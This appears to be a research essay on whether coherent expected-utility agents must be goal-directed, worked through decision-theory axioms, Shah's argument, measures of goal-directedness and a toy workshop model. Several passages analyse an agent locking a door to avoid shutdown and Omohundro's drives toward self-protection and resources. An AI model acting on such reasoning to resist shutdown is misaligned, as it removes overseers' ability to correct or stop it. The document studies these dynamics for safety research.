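# Can a coherent agent be passive? Preferences without goals, their fragility and their usefulness

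## What coherence, goals and passivity mean

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires. Its standard model is the expected-utility maximiser, an agent that acts as if it had put a number on every possible outcome and always took the option with the highest average. The model doesn't require the agent to keep changing the world to raise that number, although people who worry about advanced AI tend to picture it that way. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. Nobody could exploit an inconsistency in its choices, yet it isn't trying to achieve anything. Someone could also claim that a stone, which does nothing, "prefers whatever happens", and no event would prove them wrong. Neither the robot nor the stone is much use. The question is whether an agent with consistent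 preferences can leave the world alone and still do useful work, and whether it would stay passive when its preferences are slightly off, when it has a long time to act and when it becomes more capable.

### Preferences and the four axioms

In the thinnest sense, to prefer one option to another is to rank it higher and so to take it when both are available, with or without any feeling. Some philosophers require more. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, suggests that a preference is a disposition to form a real mental ranking of two options when comparing them. A stone has no such disposition. It also would not be an agent under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which defines agents as entities capable of deliberation and action. Shah argues that if a preference is whatever the thing would choose, then thermostats and rocks seem to have preferences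 too, and it is hard to define "choosing" so that it includes AI systems but excludes rocks. The stone is best treated as a limiting case, since it is coherent only because the thin sense of preference requires so little.

Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory ranks lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in the 1940s what follows if an agent's ranking of lotteries obeys four axioms, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states compactly:

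- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them, or it is indifferent, meaning that it ranks them exactly equal. Somebody who simply can't compare an apple with an orange violates the axiom. To tell this apart from indifference, add a cent to the apple. An indifferent person now prefers the apple. A person with a preferential gap still has no preference.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Gustafsson's coffee drinker breaks this rule. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and where she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three.
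- *Continuity*: if A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Take a theatregoer who likes the stalls best, then the gallery, then staying at home. There should be some chance of a seat in the stalls, with home as the alternative, that she would swap evenly for a gallery ticket. Somebody who refuses any risk of death, however tiny, for any ordinary benefit violates the axiom.
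- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. Plenty of people would take $1 million for certain over a one-in-two chance of $3 million, and yet take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is just the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each side, so these people violate independence.

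The theorem says that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four has a utility function u, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that it ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where ω runs over the outcomes and L(ω) is the probability that L gives to ω. Each sum is an expected utility. The numbers have no natural zero or unit: multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding a constant, describes the same preferences. So set home at 0 and the stalls at 1. If the theatregoer would swap a gallery ticket evenly for a 70% chance of the stalls, the gallery has utility 0.7, and she should give it up for an 80% chance.

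An agent is coherent if it satisfies the four axioms. The axioms restrict how its preferences fit together but not what it prefers, so an agent that values every outcome equally satisfies all four.

### The money pump

The theorem applies to agents that obey the axioms, but it doesn't show why anybody should obey them. The usual argument for obeying them is the money pump, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates with fruit. Suppose somebody prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. They start with an apple and pay a trader a cent to swap it for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for the original apple. They now have the same apple and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

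The argument infers that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited, and from this that the agent is irrational. Mongin notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012) that philosophers have disputed both steps.

An agent that foresees the whole scheme can stop it, which is an objection to the first step. It knows that if it held the pear, it would buy back the apple. Accepting the pear therefore means ending up with the apple, and it prefers the quince it has. So it keeps the quince, one cent down but with a fruit it likes better than the one it started with. Gustafsson accepts this and redesigns the pump. The trader first asks for a cent to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader offers a pear for the apple, and if it refuses again, the trader makes a last offer of a quince for the apple. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take the quince. The middle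 offer is therefore in effect a choice between the pear and the quince, and it would take the pear. The first offer is in effect a choice between the apple less a cent and the pear. It prefers the apple even at that price, so it pays, although it could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all three offers. An agent resolute enough to stick to a plan of refusing would escape, so Gustafsson has to argue separately that resoluteness is not a solution.

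On the second step his claim is narrower than people often suppose. He assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, and that being rational can't depend on the luck of never meeting such a trader. The conclusion concerns the structure of the preferences. He says outright that he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to cost anybody anything. He finds arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, and for continuity only something close to one. (The related "Dutch book" arguments about bets are a different matter: as *There are no coherence theorems* points out, they constrain an agent's beliefs and leave its preferences alone.)

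Whether real systems drift towards coherence is an empirical question that the money pump alone doesn't settle. Levine thinks that competition may select for agents without exploitable preferences. AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to fix itself: it can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is big enough to bother with, the loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can change its own preferences. That leaves some pressure towards coherence, but it may be so weak that it often doesn't matter.

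Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y would give up some small amount to have X. This assumption deserves more attention in discussions of passivity, because without it an agent could avoid every money pump by preferring never to pay for anything. Money pumps also work only on agents that already want something. An agent that is indifferent to everything, including money, can hand over its last cent without losing anything it cares about.

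### A workshop with a door

A toy world, small enough to compute by hand, illustrates the remaining terms. An agent is in a workshop for ten steps. At each step it can wait, which changes nothing; work, which makes one part; or lock the door, which makes no part but keeps everybody out for the rest of the ten steps. After each step, if the door is unlocked, there is a 10% chance that someone comes in and switches the agent off for good. Finished parts stay finished. The agent knows all of this.

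A state is the world at one moment, including which step it is, whether the agent is on, whether the door is locked and how many parts are on the bench. A history is the whole sequence of states and acts. If nobody comes in, an agent that works and then waits reaches the same state as one that waits and then works, but by a different history. An agent whose utility function covers only final states must rank these two histories equally, while an agent whose utility function covers histories can prefer one. The difference matters because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.

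A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every history it might face, including those that never come up. "Always work" is a policy, and so is "lock the door, then work". Each policy amounts to a lottery over the number of parts made. Always working gives a 10% chance of exactly one part, a 9% chance of exactly two, and so on up to a 38.7% chance of all ten. Locking first gives nine parts for certain.

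Now let the agent's utility be the number of parts. If it works throughout, it makes the first part for certain, the second with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.81, and the tenth with probability 0.9^9. The expected total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^9 = (1 − 0.9^10)/0.1 = 6.51.

Locking first uses up one step of work and yields 9. Making one part and then locking yields only 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. So the agent locks the door at once, even though its utility function includes nothing about doors, switches or people.

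With n steps in place of ten, working throughout yields (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 and locking first yields n − 1.

| Steps | Expected parts, working throughout | Parts, locking first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.10 | 4 |
| 6 | 4.69 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 9 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 19 |

Locking the door is the better choice when at least six steps remain, but with five left, an agent does best to keep working. An agent that never locks the door expects fewer than ten parts however long the horizon, while an agent behind a locked door gains a whole extra part with every added step. The advantage of locking therefore keeps growing as the horizon lengthens.

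The result depends on what the agent values. If it cared only about having ten parts at the end, so that nine were as bad as none, locking would make success impossible, and the agent would work throughout for its 38.7% chance. Having a utility function therefore isn't enough to make an agent lock the door; locking must also serve that function in the agent's world.

### Goals, and the steps that serve them

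An agent is goal-directed if it chooses acts for the future outcomes they bring about, and switches to a different act when that would bring those outcomes about better. The second condition matters more, and Levine has a test case for it. If a thermostat is wired to an air conditioner in place of a heater, it will chill the room it was built to warm, because each drop in temperature triggers more cooling. The thermostat holds a temperature only while the machinery around it stays the same. A goal-directed agent that knew about the rewiring would do the opposite of what it did before, while the twitching robot would keep twitching.

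Very different goals can give reasons for the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence. In its classic statement, *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies drives because they will be present unless a designer explicitly counteracts them. His usual example, described briefly in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so letting that happen scores very badly by its own utility function. More computing power and energy would mean more or better chess, so it has a reason to get them, and its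 goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process. The same reasoning applies to the workshop. If it produced poems or solved equations instead of parts, still at one per step, every number in the table would stay the same.

Omohundro begins with systems that have goals, argues that they will come to act like coherent agents, and then derives the drives. Shah objects that people reverse this argument and treat coherence alone as enough to imply goals. Later theorems on power-seeking make the claim that agents converge on these drives more precise, but how far they apply to a passive agent depends on which preferences they cover.

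### Passive and non-trivial

An agent can be said to leave the world alone only relative to a default, which is the course of events if the agent takes a designated "do nothing" act. In the workshop that act is waiting, which leads to no parts and a 35% chance that the agent is still on after the tenth step. The world still changes under the default, since people come and go and may reach for the switch. The default can also be harmful. For a driver on a motorway, "do nothing" could mean taking both hands off the wheel or holding the lane, so someone has to choose which act it refers to.

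An agent is passive if its preferences give it no reason to depart from the default. The agent that values parts is not passive, because waiting yields 0 and locking yields 9. The stone is passive, and so is an agent that ranks the default above everything else. An agent that ranks everything equal is also passive, though it has no reason to stick to the default either. Passivity is a property of preferences, and behaviour is an unreliable guide to it. For example, a machine that values parts but has a flat battery stays still without being passive.

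Passivity alone is easy to achieve, so the second requirement is that the behaviour be non-trivial, meaning that it depends on what the agent knows and is worth something to somebody. A doorstop is worth something, but what it does doesn't depend on any knowledge. Shah imagines a machine with a model of the world good enough to predict the future, whose predictions never affect what it does. One might well call it intelligent, but its behaviour is still trivial, and he agrees wholeheartedly that nobody would build it. In the workshop, if making a usable part requires reading a drawing and setting the tools to match, then working is non-trivial behaviour, while waiting is trivial.

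The two requirements conflict because making any part departs from the default, and a passive agent has no reason to depart from it. Locking the door is also a departure, and an agent that values parts has the same reason to lock the door as to work, which is to get more parts. A builder would want the agent to work at every step and leave the door alone, even though it would then make about two and a half fewer parts.

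## Why coherence alone does not require goals

Worries about capable agents often start from coherence. An agent much smarter than people could find and repair any inconsistency they could spot in its choices, so to them it will look like an expected-utility maximiser. The second step in the argument is that expected-utility maximisers lock doors. Shah accepts the first step but rejects the second. If he is right, consistency alone doesn't rule out the agent that the builder in the workshop wanted, which works at every step and leaves the door alone.

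Shah's argument has two premises: every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function over histories, and some policies are not goal-directed. It follows that we cannot infer that an agent has goals merely because it maximises expected utility for some utility function. The inference is valid, so opponents must either attack a premise or argue that the case for worrying never depended on inferring goals from expected utility maximisation, and people have tried both.

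### A utility function for any policy

Take a policy that gives one definite act for every history. Let h be a history up to some step and a the act that follows it, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes act a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility, U, is the sum of its utility at each step. Following the policy gives 1 at every step, the maximum possible, and each departure lowers the total by 1. So the policy maximises U, whatever the policy is.

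Suppose the policy in the workshop is to work at every step. Working throughout scores 10, and locking the door first scores 9 because the policy doesn't prescribe locking. These scores depend on counting 1 for every step after someone switches the agent off, since the policy requires nothing of a machine that is off. If those steps counted 0, working throughout would score 6.51 and locking first would score 9, as for the agent that values parts. The agent would then value working rather than merely work, and it would lock the door to avoid being switched off.

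Shah's three examples of maximisers without goals are the twitching robot, an agent that always picks the act whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a table, filled in at random beforehand, that lists one act for every history. There is no particular way to exploit any of them, and none is trying to bring anything about. In the workshop, a version of the "A" agent could pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It would lock the door at once, as the agent that values parts does. But if its designer renamed waiting "idling", it would idle for all ten steps, while the agent that values parts would lock the door whatever the acts were called.

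Shah relies on an intuitive sense of "goal-directed" without defining it, which makes the second premise look weaker than it is. If we define a goal-directed agent as one that switches to a different act when that act would better achieve its outcomes, the premise holds for all three example agents, because no consequence would make any of them switch.

Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem's axioms concern lotteries. In a world without chance, somebody who knows an agent's whole policy never sees it choose between lotteries, so the only axiom left to check is transitivity, and ranking the history that actually happened above all the others satisfies it. The theorem is still useful to an agent that already has a ranking of outcomes and is unsure what its acts will lead to. With N outcomes there are infinitely many lotteries, and the theorem lets the agent settle every choice between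 them using N numbers.

Shah concedes that he would expect goal-directed behaviour, most of the time, from an agent that contains an explicitly written utility function and maximises its expectation. A written-out function must be fairly simple, and simple functions are especially likely to describe goals. The function U above is simple only in notation, because writing it out in full means writing out the entire policy.

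### States, histories and how finely to describe them

The philosopher James Dreier had made the same point about people. Suppose somebody takes an apple over a pear on Monday, a pear over a quince on Tuesday and a quince over an apple on Wednesday. She can deny that this is a cycle by saying that Monday's pear and Tuesday's pear were different options, since they came at different times and with different alternatives. If we describe options that finely, no option comes up twice, so no behaviour could reveal a cyclic preference and the axioms rule nothing out. Dreier's solution is to ask her whether those differences matter to her. If she says that a pear is a pear, whatever the day and the alternatives, then her preferences are inconsistent. That seems reasonable for people, but it relies on something other than their choices.

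The AI researcher Richard Ngo presents this as a dilemma. If outcomes are states, coherence rules out some behaviour. An agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco has cyclic preferences. But restricting preferences to states also excludes reasonable aims. Suppose you want to write a book that finds at least one reader in every year of the coming millennium. The state of the world at any one time doesn't determine whether you succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have vanished. Or suppose you want to play a song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied by playing the last note while falsely believing you had played the rest. If outcomes are histories, these aims are allowed, but any behaviour can then count as coherent, including the traveller's, since the traveller may prefer going in circles.

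Ngo adds that even preferences over states don't help much if we can only observe behaviour. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is a little older and remembers the trip, so she never faces the same state twice. An agent might also be indifferent between all states, which would make anything it does coherent. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

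Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposes defining outcomes at a level of detail between these two. Two histories count as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our world is likely to favour one over the other. Nobody cares whether a robot twitches in one random pattern or another, so both patterns belong to the same outcome. This defeats Shah's construction, because no utility function can then single out the robot's actual pattern as best.

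The workshop shows how much content the axioms regain. Suppose the number of finished parts is all that anyone cares about, and consider an agent that works once, then locks the door, then works for the remaining eight steps. Nine times in ten it ends with nine parts. One time in ten somebody comes in after the first step and it ends with one. Its expected utility is

0.1u(1) + 0.9u(9).

Locking first yields u(9) for certain, and making one part and then waiting yields u(1) for certain. This policy's expected utility is an average of u(9) and u(1), so it can't exceed both. No utility function over parts therefore makes this policy better than all the others, and it can tie for best only if the agent ranks one part and nine parts equal. So coherence does exclude some behaviour when outcomes are coarse.

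Dai's grouping still allows passivity. An agent whose utility is 1 for no parts and 0 for any other number satisfies every axiom over these coarse outcomes and has no reason to do anything but wait. The grouping also depends on which optimisation processes exist and what they favour, so anyone who uses it is arguing from facts about the world as well as from the axioms, and might do better to argue from those facts directly.

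Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, accepts Shah's core argument but thinks it rebuts a stronger claim than the people who invoke these theorems intended. She takes them to mean only that an agent already assumed to have goals must be an expected-utility maximiser, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. She agrees with Shah that even this claim has little content without further constraints.

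On Kosoy's reading, the theorems assume goals, so they don't show that a coherent agent can't be passive. The case for worrying then needs a reason to expect that an agent will care about future outcomes, and an argument that competent agents which care about outcomes will lock doors. Coherence doesn't provide the first, though there may well be other good reasons to expect it, such as training selecting for goals. Shah himself treats the likelihood of people building goal-directed agents as a separate question.

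### Coherent agents can throw away a sure gain

Shah's essay opens with the standard defence of the axioms, which is that an agent that breaks them follows a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026), a post based on joint proofs with Jingni Yang, argues that the converse fails in one important setting, where an agent can obey the axioms and still make dominated choices. The post uses the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given.

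Savage's axioms guarantee that probabilities add up over finitely many events, but not over infinitely many. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) describes how an event with positive probability can therefore split into infinitely many pieces that each have probability zero. For example, suppose somebody will draw a whole number, and the agent assigns probability zero to each particular number. The agent is offered a free bonus of 1 unit of utility if the number is 1, a half if it is 2, a third if it is 3, and so on. It would gain something whichever number came up. But the first hundred numbers together have probability zero, and the bonus for any later number is less than a hundredth, so the expected gain is at most a hundredth. The same reasoning with the first million numbers shows that it is at most a millionth. The expected gain is therefore zero, and the agent is indifferent between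 taking the bonus and leaving it.

This is a real but narrow gap in the argument that following the axioms protects an agent from exploitation. It disappears if probabilities also add up over infinite sequences of events, as most working statisticians assume, and it can't arise in the workshop, where there are finitely many outcomes. The post calls its implications for AI alignment speculative. An agent that is indifferent to a guaranteed benefit is hardly more goal-directed than the usual picture of a maximiser, so Shah's conclusion still holds.

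### What marks a goal

If coherence doesn't distinguish agents with goals from those without, we need another way to tell them apart. Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to let people measure a system's goals, or its lack of them, but offers only a start. Many existing proposals build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

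Every such proposal must avoid implying that all policies have goals just because each maximises some utility function. One can do this by penalising complicated utility functions or by restricting what the utility function is about, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions.

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as a maximiser. The twitching robot doesn't qualify, because a program can predict it by printing "twitch" over and over. Another program could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement that maximises a function giving 1 to whatever the twitching actually causes, but it would be longer and predict no better. A chess program does qualify,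 because asking what you would play if you wanted to win is a much shorter way to predict its next move than tracing its code by hand.

He also offers a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to treat it as a maximiser. Shah, replying to Fernandez, objects that this counts too many systems as goal-directed. Many people without technical knowledge have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, but that doesn't mean they should worry that it will take over the world. The objection works against the looser version, which depends on what the observer knows. It has less force against the version based on the shortest program, because the length of that program is the same whatever the laptop's owner knows.

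The stricter version has a different weakness, which is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language alters the length by at most a fixed amount, but for a simple device that amount may be larger than the whole program. The stricter version is also hard to use, because to find out whether the maximiser model fits an unfamiliar AI system, one has to work out what the system would do, and by then one may already know whether it would deceive people.

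Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn a similar idea into a probability. They describe a "device" by a rule from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises. For each kind they average over all the descriptions they allow, giving each a prior weight, and compute how probable the observed behaviour is. If M_d is that probability for devices and M_g for agents, and both kinds start out equally likely, then

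P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In the most general version, every extra bit in a description halves its weight, so an explanation ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times more probable. A falling stone is classified as a device because Newton's laws explain why it falls along a parabola, and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The policy network of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is classified as an agent because "it wants to win" is much shorter than the huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers needed to describe it as a device. The network can count as an agent even if it is entirely reactive and doesn't search through future moves.

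Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a grid where an object moves among four coloured balloons. They compared four goals, one per balloon, with about 10^14 reactive rules, and found that some paths looked more like an agent's and others more like a device's. They also allowed the goal to change along the way, so that an agent that occasionally switches goals still counts as an agent.

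MacDermott and colleagues restrict what the utility function is about. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is a score for how well the hypothesis "this system is optimising U" predicts the system's acts. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume nothing about the agent except how well it does. Then they compare the best of these model policies with blind guessing:

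MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(D) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's policy and π′ ranges over the model policies. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, π′(D) is the probability of D under π′ in the circumstances of that decision, and n is the number of available acts. The expectation E is over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and heads for it 80% of the time. The best model also gives this a probability of 80%, for an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two acts. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the score reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

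Shah's construction does not apply here unless U is about the system's own acts. If it is, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. Even when U leaves out acts, a passive agent's score depends heavily on which variables U includes. At the last step in the workshop, the door is unlocked and the agent has three acts to choose from. If U depends only on the number of parts, an agent that works scores log 3, or 1.10, the maximum, while an agent that waits scores log 1.5, or 0.41. The best model of the waiting agent is an agent that avoids making parts. Such an agent could just as well have locked the door, so the model gives waiting a probability of one half, compared with one third for a blind guess. If U also depends on the door, each act leads to a different outcome, and the agent that waits scores the full 1.10, as would a stone mistakenly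 modelled as an agent with three options.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese. It scores zero for goal-directedness because its choices make no difference to whether it gets any. But zero is also the highest score available, so in a sense every way of moving through the maze is equally goal-directed towards cheese. They also ask how specifically to describe the goal, since the mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

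MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this, since they treat the score as evidence about a system and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. A machine that values parts would also score zero if its battery were flat. For such cases, Rajcic and Søgaard describe a possible remedy: estimate what a system can do, then ask how much of that ability it uses.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly drawn reward with how likely it is to come from drawing policies at random. They generated ten thousand small worlds and trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. The most informative feature was whether the policy stays in the same state, and the policies rated as more goal-directed did this less often. Staying in the same state is therefore evidence against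 having a goal, but this depends on drawing rewards at random, and someone building an agent to stay put would not choose its reward that way.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness by preferences instead of predictions. An agent is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one that artificially gives one class double weight does.

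This definition separates two kinds of passive agent. An agent that is indifferent to everything breaks no symmetry, but one that ranks the default above every other course of events does, so it counts as goal-directed even if it never acts. Bengio and colleagues think a goal-directed system is dangerous only if it also has intelligence and what they call affordances, meaning the range of things it can do in the world.

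### Four machines

The definitions classify clear cases the same way but differ on some useful ones. The route planner in the table is a program that returns the quickest route on its map and does nothing else.

| Machine | Fernandez: shortest prediction | Orseau and colleagues: agent or device | MacDermott and colleagues: MEG | Bengio and colleagues: broken symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching robot | A mechanical rule | Device | Zero for anything the twitching can't affect | None |
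| Thermostat | Nearly a tie | Nearly a tie | High for room temperature | Arguably favours one temperature |
| Chess engine | It plays to win | Agent | High for the result of the game | Favours winning |
| Route planner | It picks the quickest route | Agent | High for the route it displays | None, if it only answers the question |

The thermostat is a borderline case because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally short descriptions. Levine's thermostat with an air conditioner shows how the two differ, but MEG does not capture this difference. That thermostat does as badly as possible at keeping the room near 20 degrees, yet its score stays high because MEG treats consistent failure like consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that would make the score negative.

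The chess engine has a goal by every definition, but that goal is about positions on a board. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, an engine whose utility function and world model cover only those positions has no reason to protect its power supply, however well it plays. Calling a system goal-directed is therefore not very informative unless we also say which outcomes the goal is about.

Definitions of goal-directedness disagree about the route planner. The shortest way to predict its output is to look for the quickest route, so it looks like a maximiser, and it also scores well on getting users to their destinations quickly as long as they follow its directions. But suppose one user always turns a street too late. If the planner pursued her arrival, it would show her a slightly wrong route so that her mistake brought her to the right place. The actual planner shows the correct route, and she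 gets lost. It isn't goal-directed with respect to arrivals, because it doesn't change its output when a different output would better bring them about. If a sponsor paid to have drivers pass its shop, and the designers weighted the routes accordingly, the planner would favour one outcome in the world over another, much like the classifier with double weight on one class.

The planner and the accurate classifier are the clearest cases of systems that are non-trivial without being goal-directed about the world. Their outputs depend on detailed information, and people find them useful. The thermostat barely qualifies, because its only information is one temperature, and the twitching robot and the random table don't qualify. But none of the useful systems is strictly passive. If the default is a blank screen, even displaying a route departs from it.

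Kosoy doubts that much follows from the example of route planners, because they work inside a map that somebody gave them. A generally intelligent planner builds its own model of the world, and from any sufficiently detailed model it will learn that resources and continued operation help with most tasks. If people carry out its plans without understanding them, they are in effect acting on its behalf. Shah replies that finding plans is not the same as pursuing them, and that the planner need not want anything. Both can be right. If someone asks a planner with no goals of its own for the plan that makes the most parts in ten steps, it will correctly return "lock the door, then work", but that person can still read the plan and refuse it.

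## Three ways to prefer that nothing be changed

Somebody who claims that a stone "prefers whatever happens" could mean that it ranks every course of events equally, that it ranks the one that actually occurs above all others, or that it cares only about what it is doing at the moment and prefers to do nothing. The difference hardly matters for a stone, which can't do anything else, but it matters a great deal for a machine that can lock a door. This division is original to this report, and discussions of the subject often switch between the meanings. AI Impacts, for instance, explains that any behaviour is coherent because the agent could have a utility function over courses of events that rates its actual history highest. In another version of the argument, AI Impacts gives a twitching creature a utility function over its actions, which returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact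 does in each situation.

### Indifference to everything

An agent that values every outcome equally has no more reason to keep still than to work or lock the door, so what it does depends on how it settles ties. Suppose the agent in the workshop picks one of its three acts at random at each step. While the door is unlocked, it has a one-in-three chance of locking it at each step, and a 60% chance (two thirds times 0.9) of reaching the next step with the door still unlocked. The chance that it locks the door at some point is therefore

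1/3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6^9) = 0.83.

So an agent that doesn't care about the door locks it about five times in six. That high rate depends on locking taking only one act. If it took ten particular acts in a row, the random agent would succeed less than once in 59,000 attempts. Indifference therefore gives some protection against long, elaborate plans, but none against harm that is easy to do by accident.

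A designer could add a rule that the machine waits whenever it is indifferent between waiting and acting. That would keep the machine still, but because of the rule rather than the preferences, which are equally compatible with a rule that it acts. The ties would also have to be exact, since any stray preference, however small, would break them. If utilities were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie between two courses of events would be zero, though designers don't choose utilities that way.

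### A favourite course of events

An agent can instead rank an outcome in which nothing has changed above all others. This preference gives the agent a reason to prevent changes, even though it may sound like the most passive preference of all.

Let the agent's utility be 1 if it is on at the tenth step and there are no parts on the bench, and 0 otherwise. An agent that only waits gets this outcome if nobody comes in after any of the first nine steps, which has a probability of 0.9^9 = 0.39. Locking the door first makes the outcome certain, so the agent locks the door to keep things as they are.

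The agent may still lock the door if we drop the clause about being on, so that utility is 1 whenever the bench is empty after the tenth step, whether or not the agent is on. In the workshop as defined, only the agent makes parts, so waiting and locking both give 1. But if whoever comes in to switch the agent off also stays to make a part, the bench stays empty only when nobody comes in. Waiting then gives 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 and locking gives 1, so the agent locks the door.

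Fernandez makes a similar point about the twitching robot. A function that gives 1 to whatever the twitching causes can be described briefly only because the description leaves out an enormous amount of detail. He imagines being given that detail as an extremely specific description of the world, with no mention of the robot's twitches, and having to bring about exactly that world. He would want more computing power to predict the results of his acts, an accurate model of his surroundings, and some assurance that nobody would turn him off too early. The robot gets this outcome without effort only because somebody chose the target after seeing where its behaviour led. One critic calls such a function a "Texas sharpshooter" utility function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

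The argument works only if the description leaves out the agent's own acts. Suppose the favourite history in the workshop is that the agent waits ten times with the door unlocked and nobody comes in. Waiting gives a 35% chance of exactly that history, while locking the door rules it out, so the agent waits. This is why a function that rates the actual history highest can fit any behaviour, as AI Impacts claims. But the agent waits only if near misses have little value. If the same history with a locked door were worth half as much, the agent would lock the door first, because locking would have an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0.35 for waiting.

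### A preference about the present act

Finally, the agent could rank the acts available to it now by their kind, regardless of their consequences. This ranking is surprisingly hard to write as a utility function over histories.

The obvious attempt assigns a value of 1 to each step the agent spends waiting. This agent locks the door first, because it then gets 9, compared with 6.51 if it never locks the door. The numbers are the same as for the agent that values parts, because this agent accumulates waits instead.

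Shah's general-purpose function, which gives 1 for each step at which the agent follows its policy, has the same problem if the steps after shutdown count for nothing. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), one of his sources for the construction, uses a slightly different function. To argue that some reward function would produce acceptable behaviour, it gives a trivial example that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to a set H of acceptable histories. A co-author, apparently David Krueger, explained in the comments on Shah's essay why the difference matters. An agent that takes a wrong act should get nothing at any later step, because otherwise it might depart from the policy once to collect more utility later, for example by avoiding shutdown. Shah agreed. He had been assuming an infinite horizon on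 which nothing ends the run, and in that case either function works. In the workshop, for example, the agent would have no reason to lock the door if nobody ever came in, because it would get nine waits by locking it and ten by leaving it alone.

Under this forfeiture rule, locking first gives 0 and waiting throughout still gives 6.51, so the agent waits. Locking later doesn't help, because the agent gives up everything from that step on.

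A simpler function gives 1 if the agent does nothing but wait while it is on, and 0 otherwise. With this function, waiting gives 1 for certain, even if someone switches the agent off after the first step, and locking gives 0, so this agent also waits.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy is optimal under some reward function by giving 0 to acts the policy might take and −1 to all others. In the workshop, waiting throughout then gives 0 and locking first gives −1. Each step while the agent is on gets 1 less than in the first attempt, but a step after shutdown gets 0 in both. Subtracting the same total from every outcome would leave the preferences unchanged, but here the total depends on how many steps the agent is on for. Shutdown is therefore as bad as a departure when waits earn 1, and as good as waiting when departures get −1.

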